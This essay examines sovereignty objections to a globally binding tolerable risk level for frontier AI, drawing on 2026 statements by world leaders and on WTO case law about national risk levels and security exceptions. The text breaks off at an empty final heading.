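# Sovereignty Objections to a Globally Fixed Tolerable Level of Frontier AI Risk

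## What a global risk limit would ask states to give up

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The companies that build them are in a handful of countries, with the United States and China in the lead. Some of the harms researchers fear, such as a biological weapon made with an AI system's help or an AI agent its operators can no longer control, could spread well beyond the developer's country. Some proposals would therefore have states agree on how much of this danger to accept. A tolerable risk level is the highest probability of a stated harm, over a stated period, that a decision-maker will accept. A global risk limit is a single tolerable risk level for frontier AI that binds all participating states. No existing treaty contains one. Governments that resist the idea usually appeal to sovereignty, a state's legal authority to make final decisions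 within its jurisdiction, free of outside command.

Companies and governments have already promised to set something close to a tolerable risk level, each for themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies undertook to define the thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate mitigation, "would be deemed intolerable", and 27 nations and the European Union said they intended to define such thresholds too. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recount both pledges in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, but they found no common definition or scale for deciding which risks are intolerable. The pledges also did not settle whose threshold would prevail if two governments set different ones.

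### What a limit has to specify

A figure such as "one in a million" would become a limit only once negotiators had settled what harm it refers to, over what period, for what unit, who makes the estimate and who acts on a breach. Each of these choices changes how much a state gives up.

Raman and colleagues' broad definition of intolerable risks covers severe harm to public safety and human rights, as well as inequality, economic loss and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". A government might let outsiders cap the chance of mass death but still refuse to let them decide which changes in its society's values are unwelcome. States would give up much less under a limit that covered only physical catastrophe.

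The period a risk limit covers, and whether it applies to each developer or to the whole world, can change the real level of risk by a factor of ten or a hundred. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, held steady for a century, adds up to about 1 in 100. If the limit applies to each developer separately, twenty developers can all comply at 1 in 10,000 a year while the world bears a yearly risk of about 1 in 500. Only a limit on the worldwide total caps the risk a bystander faces. But countries would have to share that total, and one that wants to start building frontier systems later may find that others have already used it up.

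Estimation is probably the hardest of the five. Koessler and colleagues (2024) argue for defining thresholds mainly in terms of risk itself, meaning likelihood and impact. But there is no record of past AI catastrophes to base estimates on. Estimates for rare or novel disasters rest on debatable assumptions, and Raman and colleagues warn that they may yield a very broad plausible range instead of a clear line. If one competent team puts a system's yearly risk at 1 in 1,000,000 and another puts it at 1 in 10,000, whether the developer meets a legal limit of 1 in 100,000 depends on whose estimate counts.

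Regulators have so far relied on proxies for risk. The EU's AI Act and a US executive order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025 both used compute, the amount of computation a model requires, to identify models for closer attention. Using a proxy lets officials avoid arguing about probabilities, but compute has no standard method of measurement, and a model's capability is an imperfect proxy for its risk. Raman and colleagues recommend adding a margin of safety to cover the uncertainty. That seems sensible, but choosing the width of the margin means deciding how much risk to accept, so whoever sets it also partly sets the tolerable level of risk.

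Finally, the parties would need to decide how to respond to a breach. They might require only a public report, or they might require the host government to halt a training run. They might also authorise other states to impose penalties. A treaty that didn't specify the response would contain little beyond the numerical limit.

### Choosing, judging and enforcing

People who talk of "ceding sovereignty" over AI risk tend to conflate three powers that a state could give up separately: setting the tolerable level of risk, judging whether a developer meets it, and enforcing it.

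If a treaty fixes the tolerable level of risk but lets each government certify its own developers, the parties give up the choice of level. They still keep much of their practical freedom, because risk estimates can range so widely. A state that sets its own level in domestic law and invites foreign inspectors to test its developers against it keeps the choice but shares the judgment of compliance, and it may well find the inspectors more intrusive than a treaty level would have been. Enforcement is a separate matter. A treaty can oblige a government to use its own police and courts against a developer, or it can empower an outside body to act on the government's territory, which states have much more reason to fear.

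Under the law of treaties, codified in the Vienna Convention of 1969, a treaty binds the states that consent to it, usually by ratifying or acceding to it. It creates no duties for other states unless they agree to them. A party must perform the treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. A global risk limit set by treaty would therefore bind only the states that accepted it, and the complaint that foreigners would dictate a nation's risks is weak when the nation is free to decline. The complaint is stronger when a state consents once and the other parties later tighten the limit, or when staying out would do the state so much harm that its consent is a formality.

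States can also agree without binding themselves. A state that breaks a binding rule breaks the law and gives the other parties a legal claim, while a state that abandons a non-binding commitment faces political consequences at most. A binding text is not necessarily stricter or more precise than a voluntary one. The UN's current arrangements for AI are non-binding. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes two bodies that the General Assembly set up in August 2025, a scientific panel to assess evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to build shared agreement. Neither can order a government to do anything. A state might accept the number in a global risk limit as good advice and still reject the limit because it is binding.

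### An illustrative case: states A, B and C

The following figures are illustrative. They are not estimates of the risk from any real system.

States A and B each host frontier AI developers. The systems in each state carry a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of causing a global catastrophe. State C hosts no such developers, and its government would accept a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000,000. If the two sources of risk are independent, C's yearly exposure is

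1 − (1 − 0.0001)² ≈ 0.0002,

or about 2 in 10,000. That is 200 times the level C chose. Over fifty years C faces roughly a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe, where its own level would have allowed about 1 in 20,000.

C cannot reduce its exposure through domestic law, even by banning frontier AI outright, because the risk comes from A and B. (Whether A and B owe C anything under the no-harm rule, a state's customary duty to prevent significant harm from its territory to other states, is a separate question.) A's control is also limited, because half of the risk to its own residents comes from B. A government in A that would tolerate a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 would already face double that.

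The effect of a limit depends on how the parties write it. A limit of 1 in 10,000 per state would change nothing, since A and B already comply. A worldwide limit of 1 in 10,000 would require A and B to each halve their risk, if they split the allowance evenly. By joining, C would formally accept a level 100 times higher than the one it wanted, though it would still be better off than before. To give C the level it chose, A and B would each have to come down to 1 in 2,000,000, a 200-fold cut, and they would bear nearly all the burden. A single limit overrides some state's choice wherever the parties set it, but having no limit also overrides C's choice, without C's consent.

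### The objection in 2026

President Trump has put the case against international control more bluntly than any other leader of a state in A's position. On 22 September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that his country wanted no part of international control over AI, which he called a "globalist scheme", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). One of his reasons was growth, and he said he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution". Another was the American lead over China, which he put at "a lot", according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026). He also said that the Justice Department would watch the technology and that US law enforcement would rein in the sector if needed. Elsewhere in the speech he attacked the UN for serving "globalist bureaucrats who nobody ever elected", a complaint that applies readily to any risk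 regulator the UN might create.

Trump also repeated his view that AI safety warnings are a hoax, which is a claim about the size of the risk and has no bearing on who should decide about it. If he is right, American systems already pose far less risk than any plausible limit would allow, and the United States would give up little by accepting one, apart from having to undergo inspections. His promise that law enforcement would step in if needed is closer to a sovereignty argument, because he concedes that some conduct by AI companies would justify state action but reserves for Washington the power to judge that conduct and enforce the rules.

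Trump returned to the theme on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a meeting of leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), which itself works by consensus and voluntary commitments. He said AI was "almost completely good" but had "bad elements" that needed careful management. Accounts of his next sentence differ by one word. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has him opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", where SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) also has "globalist", in Turkish, but IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House pool reports, has "robust" instead. The word determines whether he was objecting to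 strict rules from any source, including Congress, or to who makes the rules. The September speech makes "globalist" the likelier reading, and Hürriyet Daily News adds that Trump has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China.

When President Xi Jinping met Trump the same day, he by contrast called for the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese-language report *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026) adds that Trump named super intelligence among the fields for closer cooperation. Neither account mentions Xi proposing a numerical limit or an outside judge, and such coordination would leave China with all three powers. US Treasury Secretary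 Scott Bessent said in an interview afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Washington will evidently accept some shared rules with its main rival, but the one Bessent described governs conduct and sets no level of risk, and he mentioned no third party that would check it.

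UN Secretary-General António Guterres starts from the position of state C. On 16 September he argued that neither AI nor its risks stop at borders, and that isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied voluntary pauses will not solve the problem. He also said that the first responsibility of any government is to protect its citizens, including from AI threats (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). That is also a sovereignty argument, and it supports cooperation. On 22 September he proposed a multilateral AI risk management framework, and two months later, at a summit in Barbados, he urged states to develop it within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said there that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. She also relayed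 the participants' call for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, evidently seeing no conflict between the two.

Guterres gave more detail before the Security Council on 24 November, asking for common baselines for frontier AI systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). These requests mostly concern how risk is judged. The baselines could grow into a shared level of risk, but he named no number and no body with power to enforce one, so what Trump rejected in September was already looser than a global risk limit. Even the looser version is unlikely to succeed. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that any UN role beyond convening discussions depends on persuading the US government and its allies,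 "an extremely uphill task".

Statements like Trump's combine objections that need different answers, and five recur when states resist a common limit. The most general is that each state has the right to choose its own level of risk, as A does when it settles on 1 in 10,000 and tells C not to interfere. The second is that no outsider may judge what a state's national security requires, a position the United States also takes on the security exceptions in trade law. The third, raised by poorer states, concerns development. A limit set now could preserve the advantage of countries that already have frontier systems and make latecomers bear the burden of a danger they did not create. The fourth is distrust of rivals. A may fear that it will comply while B cheats, or that B's inspectors will leave with its secrets. Finally, some governments will accept common standards as advice and object only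 to a legal duty to follow them.

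## How trade law lets each state choose its own level of risk

The claim that each state may choose its own level of risk rests on a distinction between estimating a risk and accepting it. A toxicologist can estimate that a food additive will kill one consumer in a million. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much people value what the additive gives them, how they weigh a small chance of an irreversible loss against a steady gain, and whether the people who profit are also the people in danger. People who agree on every number can still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable, and further measurement will not settle the matter. According to this argument, experts have no special authority over a disagreement about values, and foreign experts have even less. On this view, a self-governing people should decide through institutions it can hold to account, and an outside body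 that fixes the level takes a political decision away from it.

The argument is persuasive for frontier AI. Two governments could agree that a new system carries a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, and one might approve it because it speeds up medical research while the other refuses. Neither would have miscalculated the risk. But the argument rests on the assumption that the people who choose a risk also bear it. That assumption holds fairly well for food, the area where international law has developed the argument most.

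### What the agreement grants and what it demands

The World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, which entered into force in 1995, covers food safety and animal and plant health. Governments negotiated it because they feared that, as other trade barriers fell, states would use health rules to shield their own producers from competition. They did not agree on how safe food should be. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato et al., 2025) reprints a guide in which WTO officials state that governments will continue to set the level of protection in their own countries, and that no international body will do it for them.

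The treaty calls the level a state chooses its "appropriate level of protection". Annex A defines this as the level that the state taking a measure deems appropriate to protect life or health "within its territory", and the definition includes no outside test of what is appropriate. A note adds that many members call the same thing the "acceptable level of risk". Choosing a level of protection therefore also sets a tolerable level of risk, since a high level of protection means a low tolerance for risk.

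In return, a state accepts limits on how it pursues its chosen level. Article 3.1 requires it to base its health measures on international standards where they exist, such as those of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a food-standards body run by two UN agencies. Article 3.3 allows stricter measures if the state has a scientific justification or if its chosen level of protection requires them, as long as it also complies with Article 5.

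Most of the conditions are in Article 5:

- **Articles 5.1 to 5.3** concern evidence. A state must base its measures on an assessment of the risk. The assessment must take account of the available science, production processes, inspection methods and the prevalence of disease. For animal and plant health, the state must also consider economic factors, such as the production it would lose in an outbreak and the cost of eradicating the disease.
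- **Article 5.4** concerns the level itself. When choosing it, a state "should" take into account the aim of minimising harm to trade. The neighbouring provisions use "shall".
- **Article 5.5** concerns consistency. A state must avoid arbitrary or unjustifiable differences between the levels it chooses in different situations, if those differences result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.
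- **Article 5.6** concerns the measure. It must not restrict trade more than the chosen level requires. A state breaks this rule only if another measure is reasonably available, achieves the same level and restricts trade significantly less.

Only Articles 5.4 and 5.5 address the level of protection, and neither caps it. Article 5.4 is advisory, and Article 5.5 applies only to differences among a state's own levels. *Appropriate level of protection* (2013), a book chapter on Australian practice, treats it as well established that national sovereignty prevails in setting the level. It also points out that the treaty gives no guidance on what makes a difference arbitrary, which leaves considerable discretion to whoever judges the dispute.

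### Stricter than the international standard: the hormone dispute

The United States and Canada challenged a European ban on meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. Codex had standards for five of them, and the European Communities (EC), as the EU was then known in trade law, wanted more protection than those standards implied. A WTO panel, the tribunal that first hears a dispute, ruled in 1997 that a state's measures had to conform to the Codex standards unless the state could justify an exception.

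The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, disagreed in its January 1998 report on *EC – Hormones*. It reasoned that Codex standards are recommendations and that the panel's reading would have turned them into binding norms. It would not "lightly assume" that sovereign states had meant to take on the heavier of two possible obligations. It described a state's right to set a higher level of protection as "an autonomous right", so a state that uses it isn't asking for an exemption from a general rule.

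The right was conditional, though, and the ban failed because the EC could not connect it to a risk assessment. The judges' test was fairly generous. They required a rational relationship between the measure and the assessment but set no minimum level of risk. They also allowed a responsible government to act in good faith on the view of a minority of qualified scientists, especially when the danger is life-threatening.

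One of the panel's scientific advisers, Dr Lucier, estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating meat from hormone-treated cattle. The judges noted that, on his estimate, up to 371 people in the EU could get cancer this way. They gave the figure little weight because Lucier had not derived it from studies of hormone residues in meat, and the studies that did examine those residues had found the hormones safe when farmers followed good veterinary practice. They did not reject it as too small to matter.

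The EC replied that some farmers would not follow good practice. The panel had excluded this point by separating scientific "risk assessment" from "risk management", a policy exercise involving social value judgments. The Appellate Body rejected that division because the term "risk management" does not appear in the treaty. It held that a risk assessment may cover misuse and weak enforcement, since the relevant risk includes what people face in the real world as well as what is found in a laboratory. But the EC had never properly assessed the danger from misuse, so the ban still broke the treaty.

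This part of the ruling complicates the argument from value judgements. States still choose their level of risk, but they must assess facts that include how people and institutions behave, and a tribunal can review how well they do so. Although the European Commission lost the argument about its ban, it prevailed on who sets the level of risk. It welcomed the decision as a victory for consumers, according to CORDIS's *WTO ruling in favour of EU position on hormones*.

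### Australia's salmon ban

The clearest statement of the right came later that year, in a dispute over salmon imports. Australia did not restrict these imports until 1975, when it banned salmon that had not been treated in a way likely to keep out disease. In practice this let in heat-treated salmon but kept out fresh, chilled and frozen salmon for general sale. The WTO's panel report *Australia – Measures Affecting Importation of Salmon* (1998) describes a ban that at first mainly protected recreational trout fishing. Commercial salmon farming began in Tasmania only in 1986–87, and national output grew from about 20 tons a year to about 6,192 tons in 1994–95. Canada, which exported more than 50,000 tons of fresh and frozen salmon in 1996, wanted to sell in Australia. Australia named 24 disease agents that Canadian salmon might bring in, none of them a concern for human health.

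In May 1995, a draft report by Australian officials recommended relaxing the ban to admit wild, ocean-caught Pacific salmon under certain conditions. The final version, in December 1996, recommended keeping the ban, and the Director of Quarantine followed it. Canada took the case to a panel and won in June 1998, and both countries appealed.

In *Australia – Salmon* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body rejected a panel's attempt to infer Australia's level of protection from its import ban. The panel had presumed that the ban gave at least as much protection as Australia wanted. An import ban reflects a zero-risk level, but Australia had consistently said that it wanted a "very conservative" level that would bring the risk down to "very low levels" without eliminating it. The Appellate Body held that the panel had no power to replace that stated level with one of its own, because choosing the level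 "is a prerogative of the Member concerned".

The judges then distinguished the level of protection, which is an objective, from the health measure, which is an instrument for reaching it. A state decides how much risk it will accept and then picks a measure to match. No tribunal can revise the state's objective, but the measure can be challenged on the ground that a milder one would achieve the same objective. The judges noted that a measure stricter than the state's own declared level of protection could also break the agreement.

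A tribunal can make that comparison only if it knows the state's objective. The treaty does not expressly require a state to specify one, but the judges found an implicit duty to do so in several of its provisions. The state does not have to give a number, but it cannot be so vague that Article 5.6 becomes impossible to apply. If it is, a panel may infer the level from the measure the state uses, because otherwise a government could escape its obligations by not stating its objective.

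Australia had stated its level of protection clearly enough, but its risk assessment was inadequate. The judges held that an assessment must name the diseases the state wants to keep out, evaluate how likely they are to enter and spread and what the consequences would be, and evaluate that likelihood again under each measure the state might use. A state could express the likelihood in words or numbers. Australia's final report named the diseases, but it often said only that harm was possible, and it listed five quarantine options without properly comparing their effectiveness. Scientific uncertainty did not excuse these gaps. The judges added that a state may still choose zero risk as its level of protection, provided that the risk it wants to exclude is ascertainable and not merely theoretical.

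Australia was also inconsistent, because it admitted frozen herring for bait and live ornamental fish, although the evidence suggested that they carried at least as much disease risk as the salmon. The panel had suspected that pressure from the domestic salmon industry had caused the unexplained change between the draft and final reports. The appeal judges considered this together with the poor risk assessment and the large gap between banning salmon and tolerating bait, and upheld the finding of a disguised restriction on trade. They did not decide whether a milder measure would have met Australia's chosen level of risk, because nobody had established what the alternatives would achieve.

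Canada won its case, but Australia remained free to be as cautious as it liked about fish disease. A global risk limit would involve three powers. Australia kept the power to set the level, and it shared the power to judge compliance with an international tribunal and its scientific advisers. Trade law therefore gives a government good grounds to object to a common level of AI risk. But trade law also subjects the government's reasoning to outside review, and Trump's refusal of international control in September would seem to rule out such review as well.

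### When the risk leaves the territory

AI risk falls outside the agreement, so the agreement can serve only as a model. How well it fits depends on which state creates the risk and which is exposed to it. Annex A defines health measures as those that protect against risks "within the territory" of the state that takes them. Australia wanted to protect its own waters, and Canada never claimed a right to decide how much fish disease Australians should accept. A state that hosts frontier AI developers is closer to Canada's position, because the danger starts on its territory and can spread to others.

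In that situation, the importer's level governs under trade law. Article 4.1 lets an exporting state insist that a trading partner accept its different safety methods if it objectively demonstrates that they achieve the importer's level of protection. The exporter must also give the importer reasonable access for inspection and testing. In the earlier example, the systems in A carry a hundred times the yearly risk that state C would accept. Under a rule like Article 4.1, A would have to close that gap, demonstrate to C that it had done so, and let C's inspectors into its laboratories. A government in A that appealed to trade law to keep foreigners out of its decisions on risk would probably not want these obligations.

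Countries can choose different levels of risk in trade because border controls can keep a hazard out. Canada can accept a salmon disease while Australia excludes it. Border controls cannot stop a pandemic or a runaway AI agent, so whatever risk A accepts for itself, it also accepts on C's behalf. The right to choose one's own level of risk therefore supports C's complaint as much as A's refusal, and arguably more, because C asks only for protection within its own territory, whereas A needs the right to extend to everyone else's.

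The argument also has limits for C. Trade law allows a state to choose zero risk, so if every state could enforce its own level against AI risk from abroad, the most cautious government could veto frontier AI everywhere. A zero-risk policy on salmon would have closed one export market to Canada, but C's zero-risk policy on AI would also shut down A's industry at home. The agreement does little to resolve that conflict. A rule like Article 5.4 would at most be advice to C to consider the harm its choice does to others.

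State A has better arguments than the claim that its risks are its own affair. Some AI harms, such as biased hiring decisions or faulty benefit assessments, stay largely inside the country that permits the system. The trade model suits these harms well because the people who bear the risk can vote on it, and negotiators could leave them out of a global risk limit. State A can also appeal to its general authority over its territory, which does not depend on trade law. That authority lets it govern its own developers, but does not show that it may decide how much danger State C's residents should accept. The no-harm rule, not trade law, determines what State A owes State C for harm that crosses the border.

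### Duties that need no common level

States that reject a common level could still accept some of the duties that Australia failed to meet, but for frontier AI those duties would have to bind the state that permits a system. The trade agreement places them on the state that restricts something. It limits excessive caution but sets no minimum level of protection, so a government that does nothing about a risk has no measure to justify and needs no risk assessment. *European Communities Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* describes how states invoked the agreement against an alleged European moratorium on approving genetically modified organisms, which was to last until stricter rules were in place. If negotiators copied the duties unchanged into an AI treaty, A could use them to challenge a similar pause in C but would not have to meet them itself.

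The duty to state a level is the easiest to apply to AI. Each government would publish its tolerable risk level for frontier AI on its territory. The Appellate Body did not ask Australia for a number, but for AI governments probably need to give one, or at least a range, because "very low" might mean 1 in 1,000 a year to one official and 1 in 10,000,000 to another. If a government kept silent, others could infer its level from its conduct, as a trade panel may. A state that licenses a system after its own assessors put the yearly risk at 1 in 10,000 evidently accepts at least that much risk.

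A duty to assess risk would be harder to meet, but other states would learn more from it. Under the salmon test, A would have to name the catastrophes it was guarding against, evaluate the likelihood of each, and then evaluate how likely each would be under each available safeguard, such as tighter security for the model or release only to vetted users. After the hormone ruling, the assessment should also cover misuse and weak enforcement, as well as a developer's laboratory tests.

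The lack of past AI catastrophes again makes the risk hard to estimate, but Article 5.7 offers a partial answer. When the evidence is insufficient, a state may take a provisional measure based on the information it has, but it must seek better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. An AI version of this rule could let a government hold back a system on those terms, or require the government to put an expiry date on any permit it grants while the evidence is insufficient.

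A consistency requirement would be useful mainly against double standards. A government that barred a rival's models as dangerous while licensing domestic models with the same estimated risk would have to explain the difference. In the salmon case, two situations were comparable if they involved a similar disease or similar consequences. On that reasoning, one could also compare AI with other technologies, for example by asking whether a state tolerates the same risk of a pandemic started with an AI system's help as of one that escapes from a laboratory. Such comparisons would rarely be decisive. The judges in the hormones case did not expect perfect consistency, because governments set their risk levels ad hoc as new risks appear. They also thought it absurd to demand that the EC treat hormones that occur naturally in food like those that farmers add.

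Someone would have to review states' decisions about AI risk. In trade disputes, panels review a state's risk assessment by making what the treaty on WTO disputes calls an "objective assessment of the facts", usually with help from scientific experts. They neither redo the assessment from scratch nor simply defer to it. A state could accept that kind of review of its AI decisions without letting anyone else change its chosen level of risk. It might still try to avoid the review by citing national security, as states do under the security exception in trade law.

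Even if every state accepted these duties, C would gain only modestly. If A announces a risk level of 1 in 10,000, supports it with a sound assessment and treats foreign and domestic models alike, it complies fully, and C's exposure does not change. The duties would matter most when a government permits more risk than it admits. Suppose A had announced 1 in 100,000 and a competent assessment then put the risk at 1 in 10,000. A would have to make its systems safer or tell its voters that it accepts ten times the risk it had announced. If A made them safer and B did nothing, C's yearly exposure would fall from about 2 in 10,000 to about 1.1 in 10,000, still 110 times the level C chose.

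## National security exceptions and who judges them

A government that has agreed to a limit, or merely to explain its own level of risk, can still claim that national security requires it to break the rule. Most trade treaties allow for such claims, and states disagree mainly about who decides whether a particular claim is sound. If the state itself decides, it can drop the rule whenever it likes. If a tribunal decides, foreigners are second-guessing a government about the defence of its own people. WTO members have argued about this in a series of disputes since 2016. The same argument would be harder to avoid over frontier AI, because armed forces want these systems too. (Some AI laws sidestep it by leaving military systems out altogether.)

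### What Article XXI leaves to the state

Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty at the core of WTO law, is a security exception. Paragraph (a) lets a state withhold any information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Paragraph (c) covers action under the UN Charter to keep the peace. Most disputes concern paragraph (b), which lets a state take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to the arms trade or the supply of a military establishment, or is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

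The words "which it considers" can be read as applying to more or less of that sentence. On the narrowest reading, the state judges only whether its action is necessary. On a wider one, it also decides what its essential security interests are. On the widest, it also decides whether there is an emergency, which makes Article XXI a self-judging exception, meaning that the state invoking it decides for itself whether its conditions are met.

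Negotiators can settle the matter in the treaty text, and some have. Weiler and colleagues reprint the security clause of the 2018 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, which drops the three circumstances and lets a party apply whatever measures "it considers necessary" for its own essential security. RCEP, the 2020 agreement among fifteen Asian and Pacific states, keeps a list but adds national emergencies and the protection of critical infrastructure such as power and communications. Negotiators of a treaty on AI risk would face the same choice, and it could matter more than the numerical limit they set.

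### Russia's transit restrictions

No panel interpreted Article XXI until Ukraine brought a case against Russia. In 2014 Ukraine changed its government and turned towards the EU, and an armed conflict with Russia followed. From January 2016 Russia made road and rail freight from Ukraine to Kazakhstan detour through Belarus, with special seals and registration cards. In July it banned the transit of many goods. Ukraine complained that these restrictions broke Russia's trade obligations.

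Russia offered no defence on those obligations. It argued that a WTO panel had no jurisdiction once a state had invoked Article XXI, and that no one else could re-evaluate the state's assessment. Any other reading, in its view, would interfere in the affairs of a sovereign state. The United States, a third party in the case, eventually accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but called the dispute "non-justiciable", because no legal criteria existed for judging how a state views its own security.

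The panel rejected both arguments in its April 2019 report, which Weiler and colleagues reprint. It reasoned that the three circumstances in paragraph (b) are meant to limit a state's discretion, and that they could not do so if the state decided for itself whether they existed. A tribunal can establish as a matter of fact whether there is a war or emergency and whether the state acted during it. The widest reading would also make a state's trade obligations depend on "a mere expression of the unilateral will of that Member".

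The negotiating record from 1947 mostly supported the panel. American negotiators had proposed the text, and one of them said that an exception for anything related to a member's security "would permit anything under the sun". He wanted to stop countries from passing off commercial measures as security measures. But he also said that nobody could deny a state at war the right to determine its own security interests, so the record gives the current American position some support.

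The panel found that it could review Russia's claim, but it did so gently. It defined an emergency in international relations as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability engulfing or surrounding a state. Political and economic disputes do not qualify unless they raise military or public-order interests. The situation between Russia and Ukraine clearly met this test, since the UN General Assembly had recognised that it involved armed conflict and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia. The panel considered it irrelevant who was responsible for the emergency.

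The panel then said that essential security interests concern the basic functions of a state, namely protecting its territory and people from external threats and keeping order at home. Each state generally defines these interests for itself, because threats depend on its situation and how it perceives them, but it must do so in good faith. It may not relabel a trade interest as a security interest to escape its obligations, and it must describe the interest well enough to show that it is genuine. The further the situation is from war, the more detail the state must give. Russia had given very little. To avoid disclosing information, it had asked the panel a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country and the loss of control over a border. The panel found even this "minimally satisfactory", because the conflict made Russia's interest obvious.

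Good faith also applies to the link between the security interest and the measure, but the panel required only that this link be minimally plausible. Russia would have failed if its restrictions were so remote from the emergency that nobody could plausibly believe it had imposed them for security. Its restrictions on freight across a border affected by armed conflict passed easily. Russia alone could then decide whether they were necessary. The panel did not ask whether a milder measure would have worked, a question a panel must ask when it applies Article 5.6 of the agreement on food safety. The European Union had also wanted panels to check that a state had properly considered the interests of third parties, but this panel did not.

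Russia therefore won the case despite losing the argument about jurisdiction, and it welcomed the ruling. The United States called the report seriously flawed and complained that the panel had made Russia's case for it. *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a trade-law commentary published on the day of the ruling, says the three circumstances get a good deal of scrutiny and everything else gets somewhat less. It predicts that the United States would easily show an emergency, given its military operations abroad, but would struggle to connect those operations to its steel tariffs.

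### Piracy, steel and "Made in China"

The plausibility test is lenient, but Saudi Arabia still failed part of it in 2020. In June 2017, it cut all diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism. A broadcaster called beoutQ then began pirating channels from beIN, a Qatari sports network, and Qatar complained that Saudi Arabia was failing to protect beIN's intellectual property. The WTO agreement on intellectual property has a security exception worded the same as Article XXI(b), and the panel followed the reasoning in the Russian case, according to the report in Weiler and colleagues.

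The panel accepted that there was an emergency and that Saudi Arabia had sufficiently described its interest as protecting the country from "terrorism and extremism". It also accepted measures that had kept Saudi lawyers from representing beIN, since these plausibly belonged to a policy of ending all contact with Qataris. But the panel found no security reason for the failure to prosecute beoutQ. Prosecution would not have required contact with any Qatari, and the piracy also hurt rights holders elsewhere, such as European football leagues. So a state cannot use even a real emergency to excuse an unrelated breach.

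The panel in the Saudi case treated the severing of relations as strong evidence of an emergency, although it also relied on the accusations and the wider context. Japan had called it "circular reasoning" to say that cutting ties could itself constitute the emergency. Panels also do not ask who caused a crisis, so under an AI treaty a government could deepen a dispute with a rival and then use the crisis to justify exceeding the risk limit.

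The United States lost all its cases in December 2022, four of which concerned extra duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye had each brought one of the four, and the same three panellists heard them all, Raja (2022) reported in *Trade*. In the Chinese case, the WTO (2022) panel found that the United States had not imposed the duties "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The United States had relied mainly on a worldwide glut of steelmaking capacity. *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232* (2022) suggests that the result would probably not have changed if the United States had instead pointed to China or the war in Ukraine and said it needed steel for those situations.

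In the fifth case, Hong Kong challenged a United States requirement that goods made there be marked "China", introduced after China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020. The WTO panel set a higher bar than the Russian panel had, holding that an emergency must be a situation "of the utmost gravity", amounting to a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between states or other participants in international relations. It described a scale from friendly relations to complete breakdown, on which a panel could place a given situation. Many governments had expressed alarm about human rights in Hong Kong, but the United States still cooperated with Hong Kong in several areas and traded with it largely as before. The panel therefore found no emergency and did not reach the question of plausibility.

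Chaisse and Olaoye (2023), in *United States—Origin Marking Requirement*, conclude that the panel set a high threshold, and they doubt that better evidence would have won the case for the United States. They also report that Hong Kong had little money at stake. Its commerce secretary said the case was mainly meant to uphold Hong Kong's status as a separate customs territory. He wanted an international tribunal to protect Hong Kong's autonomy, although Washington saw the tribunal as a threat to US autonomy.

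None of the five rulings took effect. The Appellate Body stopped functioning in December 2019, after the United States had blocked all new members since 2016. CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* explains that WTO members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, so a losing state can block a ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. The United States did this with every security ruling it lost. Saudi Arabia also appealed, and Qatar ended that dispute in 2022 after the two countries restored relations. Washington said it would keep the Hong Kong labels. A US trade spokesman said the country would not let the WTO decide its essential security matters, according to Semafor's *The US can’t say Hong Kong products are 'made in China'*.

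These cases suggest that rivalry over AI would not by itself count as an emergency. The United States and China still trade and their presidents still meet, so their relations are well short of a breakdown. A government might have a stronger case under the second circumstance in paragraph (b), the supply of a military establishment, which requires no emergency. The Russian panel indicated that a measure must have a close and genuine relationship to that purpose. A system built for an air force would probably qualify, but one built for the public that an air force also uses is a much harder case, and none of these panels had to decide a similar one.

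### The American proposal to end review

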